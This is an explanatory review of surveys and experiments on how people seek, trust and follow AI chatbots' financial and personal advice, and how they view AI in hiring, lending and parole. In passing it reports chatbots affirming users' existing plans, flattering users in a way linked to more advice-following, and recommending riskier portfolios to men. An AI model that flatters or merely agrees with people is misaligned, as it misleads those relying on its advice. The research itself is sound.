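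Recommendations depend much more on those details. WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* describes a financial planner who asked an AI model how to structure her firm once her husband joined. It confidently recommended an S corporation, a type of company with some tax advantages. She knew enough to doubt that answer, so she kept asking, and as she gave the model more information, it changed its recommendation to a limited liability company.

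Many people ask AI for both information and advice about money. The FCA survey found that 16% of UK consumers use AI for at least one personal finance task. Of these, 72% have it summarise, explain or simplify information and 61% have it suggest what they should do, so at least 33% do both (72 + 61 − 100). Those who ask for suggestions make up about one in ten of all UK consumers.

People also use AI for harder money questions. Nearly half of the small group who had sought debt advice in the past year used AI for it, as did around a third of those dealing with pensions or investments. By contrast, *How Consumers Use AI To Achieve Financial Goals*, by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, finds that most consumers don't use AI for their most pressing money problems. Both findings can be true, because the FCA's high percentages describe only people who were dealing with each product.

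Chatbots also suggest options that users haven't mentioned. Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans to describe their finances and write requests for advice on spending and investing, then sent the requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. High-yield savings accounts appeared in 59% of the answers but only 3.5% of the requests, and government bonds appeared in 40% of the answers but only 1% of the requests. Vanguard investment products appeared in 7% of the answers. When one respondent asked how to save as interest rates fell, the answer suggested an emergency fund, low-cost index funds and investing perhaps 15% to 25% of gross pay. These people had asked for advice, so the study doesn't measure how often a request for a definition leads to a recommendation. But even users who ask only what their options are may get a list limited to those the model selected.

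The researchers also simulated 1,000 people who followed the advice every year from age 22. Nearly all of them came to own stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and had savings of more than $10,000 by age 30. Both are improvements on what the respondents had done themselves. The advice was worse after a job loss, when the model recommended sharp spending cuts even to people with enough savings to avoid them. It also recommended a larger share of stocks to men than to women. About a third of that difference remained when the researchers sent requests that differed only in the stated gender.

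Quartz (2026) reports that ChatGPT users can now connect their bank accounts and get guidance based on them. In the FCA survey, 36% of consumers said they would use an AI that reviewed their finances and made recommendations, 30% said they would use one that acted after asking permission each time, and 20% said they would use one that acted alone within goals they had set.

### The poll in which 82% trust AI

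BestMoney's *Americans Are Asking AI for Money Advice* (2026) reports that 82% of Americans trust AI for financial information and guidance. BestMoney is a comparison website that earns commissions from the brands it lists. Its figure is nearly three times the share of adults in Gallup's survey with at least some confidence in AI. Differences in the sample, the base for the percentage and the question wording probably all contribute to the gap.

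According to PLANADVISER's *Nearly Half of Adults Praise ‘Superior’ AI Finance Information*, BestMoney surveyed 1,252 adults through Prolific, the paid research website that Clear Spark Digital also used. Surveys that recruit through Prolific find far more people who use AI for their finances than other surveys do.

| Survey | Who answered | Used AI for money |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | U.S. adults aged 21 and over, past year | 14% |
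| FCA | UK consumers with a bank account, currently | 16% |
| Harris Poll for NerdWallet | U.S. adults, ever | 26% |
| J.D. Power (reported by WNYC) | 4,000 people, past three months | 40% |
| Choukhmane and colleagues | U.S. adults on Prolific, past three months | 48% |
| BestMoney | U.S. adults on Prolific | 58% |

Choukhmane and colleagues are academics with no comparison site to promote, and their sample broadly matched the population in age, gender and income. Their figure was still 48%, about the same as the share of all American adults who told Pew they use a chatbot for any purpose. The recruitment platform therefore probably raises the figures regardless of who runs the survey.

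Some of BestMoney's percentages also can't describe everyone it surveyed. It reports that 76% had acted on AI guidance about money, but only 58% had used AI for finances. Financial Planning's *82% trust AI for financial information and guidance* lists how often respondents used AI for financial advice, and the four answers, from "rarely" to "all the time", add up to 100%, with no share for "never". BestMoney probably asked those questions only of people who had used AI for finances. If it did the same with the question about trust, the 82% would be about 48% of the sample (0.82 × 0.58). The FCA survey found a similar gap, with 26% of all consumers considering AI a reliable source of financial information or advice, compared with 57% of those who had used it for finance.

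BestMoney doesn't publish the wording of its question, but "trust for information and guidance" is easier to agree to than confidence in AI's expertise. Among AI users in the FCA survey, 71% trusted AI tools to give useful guidance, but only 23% trusted them to avoid giving misleading information. The answer options may matter too, as they did in the health surveys. In an infographic from ASIC, Australia's financial regulator, 16% of young Australians completely trusted AI platforms and 48% somewhat trusted them, so the share who trust AI is 16% or 64%, depending on whether "somewhat" counts.

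### What people did with their money

Estimates of how many people act on AI's financial advice differ even more. In the NerdWallet poll, 27% of those who had asked a chatbot about money had acted on its advice, or about 7% of all adults (0.26 × 0.27). The Miami Herald reports that the figure was 85% in a survey by Credit Karma, another personal finance company. Credit Karma counted people who had used AI for financial advice, whereas NerdWallet's group included anyone who had asked a personal finance question, even someone who had only asked what umbrella insurance is and so had received no advice to act on.

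In the NerdWallet poll, one in five of the people who acted did so right away. Others first asked the chatbot follow-up questions (36%) or did more research online (29%), and 9% talked to a financial adviser. An Ohio man who spoke to WNYC sees an adviser once a year, but when he got a pay rise he asked ChatGPT whether to pay down debt or put more into his Roth IRA, a type of retirement account. It suggested the Roth IRA, and he followed the suggestion.

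Of those who acted on the advice, 39% said it had improved their finances and 29% said it had hurt them. Only about 134 people answered, so that difference could easily be due to chance. People also can't easily judge the effect of advice, since someone who bought shares in a rising market may credit the chatbot with the market's gain. In Credit Karma's survey, 80% of those who acted said AI had improved their finances and 52% said it had led them to a poor decision or mistake, so at least 32% said both.

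The FCA asked people what they did after using AI to help with a particular financial product, and allowed more than one answer.

| Product | Compared the advice with other information | Followed the AI's suggestion | Ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 62% | 25% | 3% |
| Current accounts | 72% | 22% | 2% |
| Savings accounts | 75% | 22% | 4% |
| Investments | 78% | 18% | 6% |
| Home insurance | 80% | 16% | 4% |
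| Vehicle insurance | 75% | 14% | 3% |

Only 630 people had used AI for any product, so the differences between products are imprecise. Some people who checked the AI's suggestion elsewhere and then followed it may have ticked only the answer about checking, so the figures for following the advice could be too low. Very few people ignored the advice completely.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment measuring how closely people follow AI investment advice. The researchers asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven investment products. Participants then saw a portfolio recommended by AI, randomly assigned to be aggressive for half of them and conservative for the other half, and could revise their own. They could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won, depending on how their chosen portfolio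 performed in a simulation.

After seeing the recommendation, 81% of people changed their portfolio. Of those, 95% moved towards the advice, covering about half the distance on average. The researchers measured the effect of the advice itself by placing every portfolio on a scale from 0 (the conservative recommendation) to 1 (the aggressive one). The two groups ended up 0.37 apart, so 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into people's choices. A short explanation of the AI's reasoning made no detectable difference.

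The experiment used models from early 2024 and gave everyone a recommendation without their having to ask, so it can't show how many people would seek such advice. It does show that people can take on noticeably more or less risk because of advice they only partly accept. Participants also didn't always have good reasons for keeping to their own plan. About 27% believed that their original portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but by the researchers' calculations this was true for only 3%.

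## Personal dilemmas: asking for advice and following it

Advice on personal dilemmas is hard to judge because people never find out how the other choice would have gone. Someone who turns down a promotion to spend more time with their children can't check the advice the way an investor can check an adviser's forecast against the market a year later. Surveys about such decisions often don't distinguish between asking AI for advice and following it. A student who tells a pollster that they don't use AI to make important decisions may never have asked it about one, or may have asked and then done the opposite.

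### How often people ask

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 adults in the US and the UK how often they use AI for different purposes. Everyone answered on the same scale, so we can compare how often they ask for advice with how often they look things up.

| Purpose | At least a few times a week | About daily or more | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of chatbots | 87% | 50% | 1% |
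| Information and explanations | 79% | 45% | 1% |
| Work or study tasks | 57% | 28% | 17% |
| Writing, editing and summarising | 54% | 30% | 12% |
| Advice on personal decisions or dilemmas | 45% | 19% | 12% |

Asking for personal advice was the least frequent of these uses, but 88% of the group did it at least occasionally. Park and colleagues recruited through Prolific, and half of their participants used chatbots about daily or more often, compared with 24% of American adults in Pew's February survey, so all the percentages are probably too high for the general public. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* cites an Ipsos poll in which nearly one in five Britons turned to AI for personal advice.

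Hard personal choices come up less often than things to look up, which could explain the gap between 79% and 45% even if people aren't reluctant to ask for advice. The 45% is so high that many participants must have counted small decisions, such as how to word a reply to a friend.

People are more clearly reluctant to turn to AI first when they are upset. Verasight's *Turning to AI when distressed remains unlikely* reports a September 2025 survey that asked 1,519 American adults to imagine being very upset that evening and to say how likely they would be to try an AI assistant before contacting another person. About 55% said not at all likely, 20% said not very likely, 18% said somewhat or very likely, and 7% weren't sure.

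This question is about whether people in distress would consult AI before a person, so someone who would call a friend and then talk to ChatGPT should answer that they are unlikely to. A distressed person may also want comfort rather than advice on a choice. Many respondents don't use chatbots at all. If half of adults use them, and the 18% who are at least somewhat likely to try AI before a person are all users, then that group makes up 36% of users (18 ÷ 50).

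### What experiments with algorithms found

Psychologists were measuring how people respond to advice from machines long before ChatGPT. They often used the weight of advice, which runs from 0 for someone who ignores the advice to 1 for someone who adopts it fully. People usually give advice from other people an average weight between 0.30 and 0.35. They would generally be more accurate if they averaged their own guess with the other person's, which is a weight of 0.5.

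A well-known set of experiments found that people give up on algorithms too easily. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to predict how well business students had done, using the same application information as a statistical model. Before the main task, each participant saw the model's results on 15 students, their own results, both or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

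Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Among those who saw both sets of results, the model was off by an average of 23 percentile points and the participants by 27. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in it in all four experiments that varied what people saw, while seeing a human's larger mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one.

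Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seemed to find the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from people in an earlier study.

| Task | Weight of advice, algorithm label | Weight of advice, human label |
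|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting songs' chart positions | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting whom a stranger would find attractive | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues described the last of these experiments to 119 researchers, who on average predicted that people would prefer the human advice.

The two sets of results are compatible because Logg and colleagues tested people who had not yet seen the algorithm make a mistake. People in the 2015 experiments who hadn't seen the model's results also either preferred it or had no clear preference. People seem to start out willing to listen to an algorithm and lose confidence once they see it make a mistake.

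People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it would replace. Logg and colleagues let people choose which estimate would determine their bonus, and 88% chose an algorithm's over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Experts relied most on their own views: seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or other people. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants.

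Personal advice rarely produces the kind of visible error that put people off in 2015. If a man stays in his job on a chatbot's advice, he can't compare his life with the one he would have had if he'd left. He may therefore keep trusting a chatbot that gives bad advice, although he might trust it less if he caught it getting a date or a train time wrong.

A later review, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025), suggests that people would probably still prefer a human adviser for personal matters. It compared attitudes to AI and to humans across many kinds of task and, according to MIT Sloan, covered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, co-author Jackson Lu explains that people prefer AI only if they think that it is more capable than a human and that the task needs no personal approach. Predicting sales can meet both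 conditions, but deciding whether to forgive a brother seldom would, because most people would want an adviser who understood the family.

But people who prefer a human adviser may still follow a chatbot's advice, especially if no human is available. To find out how often they do, researchers have to give them a chatbot's advice and check whether they follow it.

### Three-quarters said they had followed the advice

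Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They recruited 2,302 British adults through Prolific in July 2025. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about their situation. The researchers then randomly assigned about eight in nine to discuss a problem in that area with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The rest talked to it about a hobby or interest.

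Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The researchers had also varied the chatbot's instructions. Giving it access to the participant's personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Telling it to be more specific, or to emphasize safety more, made no detectable difference.

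The researchers paid these participants to talk to a chatbot and told them to treat its advice with caution. The sample could therefore include people who would never have asked a chatbot about a personal problem, and the trial measures how willing people are to follow advice they didn't seek.

People followed serious advice about as often as trivial advice. An AI model rated how consequential the chatbot's main suggestion was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. More than 60% of people said they had followed suggestions that rated high on these measures. Participants were most likely to follow advice on problems of moderate severity, but 62% of those who called their problem very severe also followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that most people raised fairly low-stakes issues, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions such as whether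 to divorce.

Religious people, younger people and those with more experience of chatbots were somewhat more likely to follow the advice. So were people whose chatbot had flattered them more, though this result comes only from an exploratory analysis. The share who followed the advice was 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. All three are below the overall figure of 75.6%, so they must have a different base.

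### What "following" might include

The 75.6% is self-reported, so it doesn't measure how many people's decisions the chatbot changed. Some people may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The hobby group's 59.5% also shows how easily people say yes. The chatbot had no instructions to advise this group but still made about 0.4 suggestions per message, and trying a recommended board game takes little commitment.

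A 20-minute conversation can also include many suggestions. Suppose a chatbot makes six and the user independently has a 20% chance of acting on each. The chance of acting on at least one is 74% (1 − 0.8⁶). If people said they had followed the advice whenever they had acted on any of it, the reported rate could be close to 75.6% even if they ignored most of the suggestions.

Some people may also have been advised to do what they already planned. If a woman already means to apologise to her sister and the chatbot advises it, she can follow the advice without being influenced by it. The weight of advice avoids this problem by recording people's first estimate before they receive advice. The trial did not record what participants initially planned to do, and it had no group that faced a personal problem without a chatbot. However, participants who found the advice more surprising were more likely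 to have followed it, which would be odd if most had heard their own plans repeated.

Getting advice on a personal problem didn't make people measurably happier than talking about a hobby. Those who had discussed a problem reported slightly lower well-being immediately afterwards than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice reported better well-being than those who hadn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. An automatic filter replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such reply.

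### A decision with real money

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* reports an experiment that measured an actual decision. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, if they won. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT, discuss it with another participant or decide alone. The final sample was 572, including the people who acted as advisers.

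| | No adviser | Human adviser | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £30.40 | £28.30 | £25.80 |
| Adviser affirmed the person's plan | n/a | 47% | 87% |
| Adviser suggested a sum | n/a | 33.3% | 63.9% |
| Average sum suggested | n/a | £35.90 | £36.70 |
| Words from the adviser per conversation | n/a | 64.5 | 525 |

People rated ChatGPT as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but none of the differences in donations was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The reported test result implies a 95% interval of about £10 less to £1 more for the difference between the ChatGPT group and the group without an adviser.

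ChatGPT may have had little effect because it mostly agreed with people. Before the conversation, participants in the two advice groups said how much they expected to give, and that amount strongly predicted what they gave. When the researchers simply asked ChatGPT how to divide the money, it allocated all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation with a person who wanted to keep most of the prize, it suggested giving much less.

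If chatbots agree with people this often, many people who say they followed a chatbot's advice may have done what they already wanted to do. But the two experiments differ in other ways, including how much an adviser can contribute. How much to give away depends partly on how generous someone feels, and an adviser has few facts to add. Someone who doesn't know how to raise a problem with their manager has more to learn from a suggestion.

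### Agreeing with the decision or with the reasons

A chatbot can recommend what a person wants to do but give reasons they don't share, or it can appeal to what they care about and recommend the opposite. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park et al.) tests whether people prefer advice that matches their choice or advice that appeals to what they care about.

The 121 participants first completed a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight dilemmas, each a conflict between two values, and saw replies from three AI advisers. In one dilemma, the writer's best friend is anxious about her 30th birthday party, but the writer is exhausted and behind on a work presentation. A participant who had put care for close friends above achievement in the questionnaire would have seen the following advice.

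| What the adviser shares with the participant | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Your friend needs you there | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | Handling a busy schedule well builds your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay home and prepare | If you go exhausted, you can't be warm or present with her | 40% |

For each dilemma, participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. They most often chose the one that shared their reasons but recommended the option they had not chosen. This adviser led the one that shared both their reasons and their decision by 8.3 percentage points, and the one that shared only their decision by 10.1 points. Chance would not easily produce either gap.

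Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative view if it appeals to what they care about. That may be right, but the researchers inferred participants' "decisions" from the questionnaire and didn't ask what they would do. On the questionnaire, 88% put fairness and care for others above personal success. So in half of the dilemmas, the adviser that shared participants' reasons but not their inferred decision usually recommended the more self-interested option and gave an unselfish reason for it. For example, it told people to take a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics because they could press for better conduct from the inside. Some participants may have wanted the job all along and liked having a respectable reason to take it. Consistent with this, the preference for this adviser was stronger in these dilemmas than in the others.

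Whether a reply shared the person's reasons made no detectable difference when the recommendation was the same (31% versus 29%). Participants may not have noticed the difference in reasons. In an earlier check of the materials, readers could usually tell which value a single reply appealed to, but they rated the difference in reasons between two replies with the same recommendation at only 3.02 out of 5.

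The experiment measured which adviser people would pick and did not require anyone to follow advice, although the paper's subtitle mentions reliance. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study by Landes and colleagues that measured whether people adopted an AI's moral advice. The researchers varied how well the AI justified its recommendations, and people seldom adopted the badly justified ones. The reasons a chatbot gives can therefore affect whether people follow its advice, at least when those reasons are noticeably poor.

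### From consulting AI to letting it act

Park and colleagues then asked participants how they would use the same advisers for new tasks, such as settling a disagreement with someone close, apologising to a friend or dividing $1,000 among charities. This time participants could refuse all three advisers, and they did so in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about letting an adviser draft a message, and 38% of choices about letting one act for them.

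Consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, so the rise in refusals from 12% to 38% probably reflects reluctance to hand over control. The 27% for drafting is harder to compare because the drafting tasks were different. People who held one value much more strongly than its rival were more likely to refuse help with advice and drafting. The third of participants with the strongest values refused in 41% of drafting choices, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest.

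The adviser that shared only people's reasons also lost its lead when participants chose an adviser for these tasks. People could easily overrule its recommendation when they were only reading advice, but an adviser that sends the apology itself would need to make the choice its user wants.

An earlier study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), also found that control matters, since people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice keeps complete control, because they can follow some of its suggestions or none. This may be why so few participants refused to consult an adviser. But their choices were hypothetical, and people might be more careful about letting AI send a real apology to a friend.

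### Is the reluctance in asking or in following?

People seem more reluctant to ask chatbots for personal advice than to follow it. Luettgau and colleagues cite surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of chatbot users regularly ask for such advice. If three-quarters of them followed it, about 15% of users would regularly ask and follow, 5% would ask and not follow, and 80% would not regularly ask. This calculation is rough because the three-quarters figure comes from people whom researchers had assigned to get advice, and who may have counted small steps as following it. But even if only a third of those who asked followed the advice, users who don't regularly ask would far outnumber those who ask and don't follow it.

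Not all of the 80% are reluctant, since some had no dilemma and others ask only now and then. The Verasight survey is better evidence of reluctance because it describes a situation in which everyone would have a reason to seek help, and three-quarters of adults said they would be unlikely to go to AI first. In the interviews, only two of 21 students said they would ask AI for decision support, but this finding is also about asking, so it can't show that students would ignore the advice.

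People sometimes don't follow advice, such as when the reasons given for it are poor. The donation experiment suggests that they may also stick to a plan they already have, much as the national security professionals did. But the British trial found no general resistance to acting on what a chatbot says. Nor did health surveys, in which people reported skipping a doctor's visit because of AI they didn't strongly trust. People who ask of their own accord may be even more willing to follow the advice than those in the trial, because someone who expects to reject a chatbot's answer has little reason to ask.

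## Hiring, loans and parole: when institutions would use AI to decide

Employers, banks and parole boards can also consult AI, but they use it to make decisions about other people. The gardener can ignore a chatbot's suggestion to cancel her doctor's appointment, but if she applies for a loan to build a greenhouse and the bank's software rates her a poor risk, she can't ignore the rating, because the bank acts on it. She didn't choose to use the software and may never learn that it exists. Consumer Reports' *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions*, based on a May 2024 survey of 2,022 adults, notes that people often don't know when companies use such tools.

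A bank uses AI as formal decision support when a loan officer weighs an AI rating before deciding, and delegates the decision when nobody reviews the rating. Some employers seem to be moving towards delegation. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (2026), they now use AI to summarise information about candidates, interview them, and carry out multi-step tasks with limited human intervention.

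### Five decisions in the National AI Opinion Monitor

The National AI Opinion Monitor is a series of surveys, led by researchers at Rutgers University, on how Americans use AI and what they think of it. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports the latest results, from 5,154 adults who answered online between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Of these, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, and 27% used AI every day.

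The researchers asked about five decisions: whom to hire, who gets a loan, who gets into college, who gets parole, and who has priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final call on any of them. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, would not use AI at all.

Others would let AI assist while a person decides (34% for hiring and 26% for parole). At least three-quarters of those who would accept AI in hiring therefore want it only to assist (34 ÷ 44 = 0.77). For parole, even if 54% would exclude AI and nearly 10% would let it decide, the three answers add up to less than 90%, so more than one person in ten was probably unsure or didn't answer.

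The sample was opt-in, with quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region. The 72% is much higher than Pew's 49% for chatbots, partly because it includes people who no longer use AI. But the share who use AI daily is close to Pew's 24%, so the sample doesn't seem to overrepresent heavy users by much.

A probability sample gave very similar results for a related decision. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare, but Want Humans Making Final Calls* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 5% of the adults in Pew's June survey would let AI decide health insurance claims on its own, and 46% want it to have no part in them. People were far more open to AI translating for patients, which 26% would let it do alone, 52% would allow with human review, and only 12% would rule out.

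Polls on individual decisions have also found more opposition than support. In April 2025 Quinnipiac University asked people whether they were comfortable with AI screening various applications, and a year later it asked whether colleges should use AI to screen new students (*Americans Want College Students Taught AI but Wary of AI Use*, 2026). The parole figures come from a 2018 Pew survey summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025).

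| Use of AI or an algorithm | Year | In favour or comfortable | Against or uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening job applications | 2025 | 30% | 64% |
| Screening loan applications | 2025 | 27% | 67% |
| Screening insurance claims | 2025 | 23% | 71% |
| Screening college applications | 2026 | 30% | 59% |
| Assessing the risk of people up for parole | 2018 | 42% | 56% |

The share of people comfortable with AI screening job applications (30%) is close to the share who would let it assist with hiring (34%). Using algorithms in parole decisions had more support in 2018 than using AI did in the Rutgers survey, where fewer than 36% would give it any role. Opposition may have grown since 2018. But people asked about algorithms four years before ChatGPT may have pictured a statistical formula rather than a chatbot.

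### Where assisting ends and deciding begins

Suppose 500 people apply for a job. Software picks 20 for a manager to interview, and the manager hires one. The manager makes the final decision, but the software alone rejects 480 applicants. Someone who told the Rutgers researchers that AI may "assist" might have had this process in mind, or might have pictured a manager who reads all 500 applications, each with an AI-written summary attached.

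The US government's rules for its own hiring partly avoid this ambiguity. In its memo *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) tells agencies to treat a use of AI as "high impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects. The software that rejected 480 applicants would presumably count as high impact, even though a manager chose the person to hire.

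Americans will accept AI in some official work where a mistake could seriously harm someone. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) asked 5,023 adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in ten areas.

| Area | Big or small role | No role |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for fraud in benefits claims | 70% | 15% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 61% | 22% |
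| Selecting who should serve on a jury | 33% | 47% |
| Making decisions about how to govern the country | 27% | 60% |

The harm an error would do can't fully explain these answers. Most people would rather miss jury service by mistake than become a suspect by mistake, yet nearly twice as many would give AI a role in identifying suspects as in selecting juries. One difference is that detectives still have to investigate a suspect, whereas selecting a jury settles who serves. People may also think computers are good at searching records. In most of these areas, though, supporters mainly wanted AI to have a small role. Only 23% would give it a big role in identifying suspects, and 5% in selecting juries.

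In December 2025, YouGov asked more directly about AI making decisions. In a survey of 1,287 American adults, 31% trusted AI at least somewhat to make recommendations or provide information. Four days later, YouGov asked another 1,187 adults whether they trusted AI systems to "go beyond providing information and make decisions and/or take actions". Only 18% did, and 53% did not. The second question could cover anything from booking a table to refusing a mortgage, and it doesn't specify whether AI would be deciding for respondents or about them. In the first survey, 68% said they would never trust AI to act on their behalf unless they could review each action.

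The British financial regulator's survey also found that fewer people would let AI act alone with their money, even toward goals they had set, than would take its recommendations. Loan applicants would have less control, since they can't set the goals of a bank's software.

### Why people want a person involved

Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers report, suggests that people draw the line at letting AI make unsupervised decisions that seriously affect people's lives. This fits the low support for letting AI make the final decision. But about half of respondents would also reject a supervised role for AI, so lack of supervision can't be their only objection.

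People may want a person to be accountable for the outcome, as a financial adviser is to a client. A bank is still responsible when its software refuses a loan, but the applicant may want to speak to someone who can explain the refusal and change it. Doubts about AI's accuracy don't seem to be the only reason people want a human involved. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted both the AI and a human, 14% wanted only the human, and 3% would rely on the AI alone.

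Some of the 81% may have been concerned with accuracy, thinking that two readers would catch more mistakes than one. The 14% is also far below the share who would exclude AI from hiring or parole. The question told people that the AI was better, and there is a right answer to whether a scan shows a tumour. No later test can establish who most deserved a college place, so a college would find it harder to prove that its software chooses better than its staff.

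Fairness is another likely concern. In a spring survey of 1,099 adult citizens, YouGov (2026) found that 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to give accurate information, 32% to make unbiased decisions and 23% to make ethical ones. The same people answered all three questions on the same scale, so this comparison is better than the one from December. The Leadership Conference, an American civil rights coalition, found that 75% of adults would require companies to prove that AI they use for decisions about jobs, loans and housing doesn't discriminate by race, gender or disability. This is weaker evidence because many people would support such a rule whether or not they thought the software was biased.

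Students who know about AI bias don't necessarily reject AI because of it, but few of them want it used in hiring. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) surveyed 100 students and found that an average of 76.7% agreed with statements showing awareness of AI bias. Only 16.3% were comfortable with AI in hiring decisions (which matches 16 of 98 students), and 10.2% found AI video interviews acceptable.

Human officials can be biased too, so some people may expect fairer treatment from software. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng, in which people generally preferred human judges to AI judges, though members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. The pattern was less simple for health insurance claims, where 39% of Black adults were open to AI playing some part, compared with 40% of White, 45% of Hispanic and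 65% of Asian adults.

The chance to appeal may matter as well. Suppose the bank's software has mixed up the gardener's records with those of another customer who defaulted on a loan. She could point out the mistake if she saw the data, but she may not know there is one if the bank tells her only that it has refused her application. Consumer Reports' *Erroneous and Unfair AI Decision Systems* (2025) warns that people in this position may have no recourse, and that secrecy makes it hard to enforce existing consumer, civil rights and labour laws. The organisation's 2024 survey found that people wanted to see and correct the data such programs use about them.

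Americans strongly support disclosure, which people need before they can appeal an AI's decision. In the Rutgers survey, 76% said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants, 77% said the same about schools and students, and fewer than 6% disagreed with either. But applicants might want disclosure for other reasons, such as avoiding employers who use AI, so the survey can't show how many of the people who would exclude AI would accept it if they had a right to appeal to a person.

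### Feeling informed and being informed

People might also reject AI in these decisions because they don't understand it. The Rutgers researchers asked people whether they understood the basics of how AI works, then had them judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate.

| | Say they understand the basics | Average score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 59% | 48% |
| Daily users | 82% | 49% |

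Since daily users are 27% of the sample, we can work out the share of everyone else who say they understand the basics:

(59 − 0.27 × 82) ÷ 0.73 ≈ 50%

Daily users were about 32 percentage points more likely than other people to feel informed, but they scored only one or two percentage points higher on the 12-statement test, which is less than one extra correct answer.

Someone who guessed "accurate" or "inaccurate" at random would score 50% on average, so neither group did better than chance. If people could also answer "not sure" and the researchers counted that as wrong, the scores would understate what people knew. Either way, daily use doesn't seem to have taught people much of what the test covered. Many users started out with little technical knowledge. According to Rutgers University's *Survey Reveals Concerns and Adoption Trends Around AI’s Rising Influence*, 53% of Americans had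 used a generative AI service in late 2024, but only 12% were familiar with the term "large language models", the technology behind chatbots.

These scores don't show that ignorance causes people to reject AI, and better-informed people may be warier of it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that people who scored well on its own knowledge test were more likely to recognise the risks of advanced AI and to support strong regulation. Frequent users and people who rated themselves as experts held views more like those of low scorers. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, so it has an interest in this result, and it asked about regulating advanced AI rather than about loans or parole. Still, the result gives employers and banks little reason to expect that teaching people about AI would increase support for it.

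### Does using AI make people more accepting?

Most daily users would not let AI make these decisions alone. For example, fewer than 10% of adults would let AI make the final hiring decision, while 27% use AI every day. Even if everyone who would let AI decide used it daily, they would make up less than 37% of daily users (10 ÷ 27), so at least 63% of daily users want a person to decide, want no AI at all, or are unsure.

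Familiarity with AI could still make some difference. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), which covers a May poll of 1,501 adults, reports gaps of 20 to 40 percentage points between daily AI users and the general public on most questions. In YouGov's December survey, Gen Z was the generation most likely to use AI weekly, and 26% of Gen Z trusted AI to make decisions or take actions, compared with 18% of all adults. Even so, 43% of Gen Z did not trust it to do this.

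These comparisons can't show whether the use or the favourable opinion came first. Income and education may also affect both. Yam and colleagues asked about eight healthcare tasks and found that richer and better-educated Americans were more open to AI in all of them. People with more money may use AI more, and may also have less to fear from a mistaken refusal. Some use is also involuntary, since 31% of employed adults in the Rutgers survey said their job requires them to use AI.

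The share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in summer 2026, but the share with confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46%, which suggests that use does not make people much more accepting of AI. By party, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, a reversal that probably has more to do with politics than with experience of chatbots.

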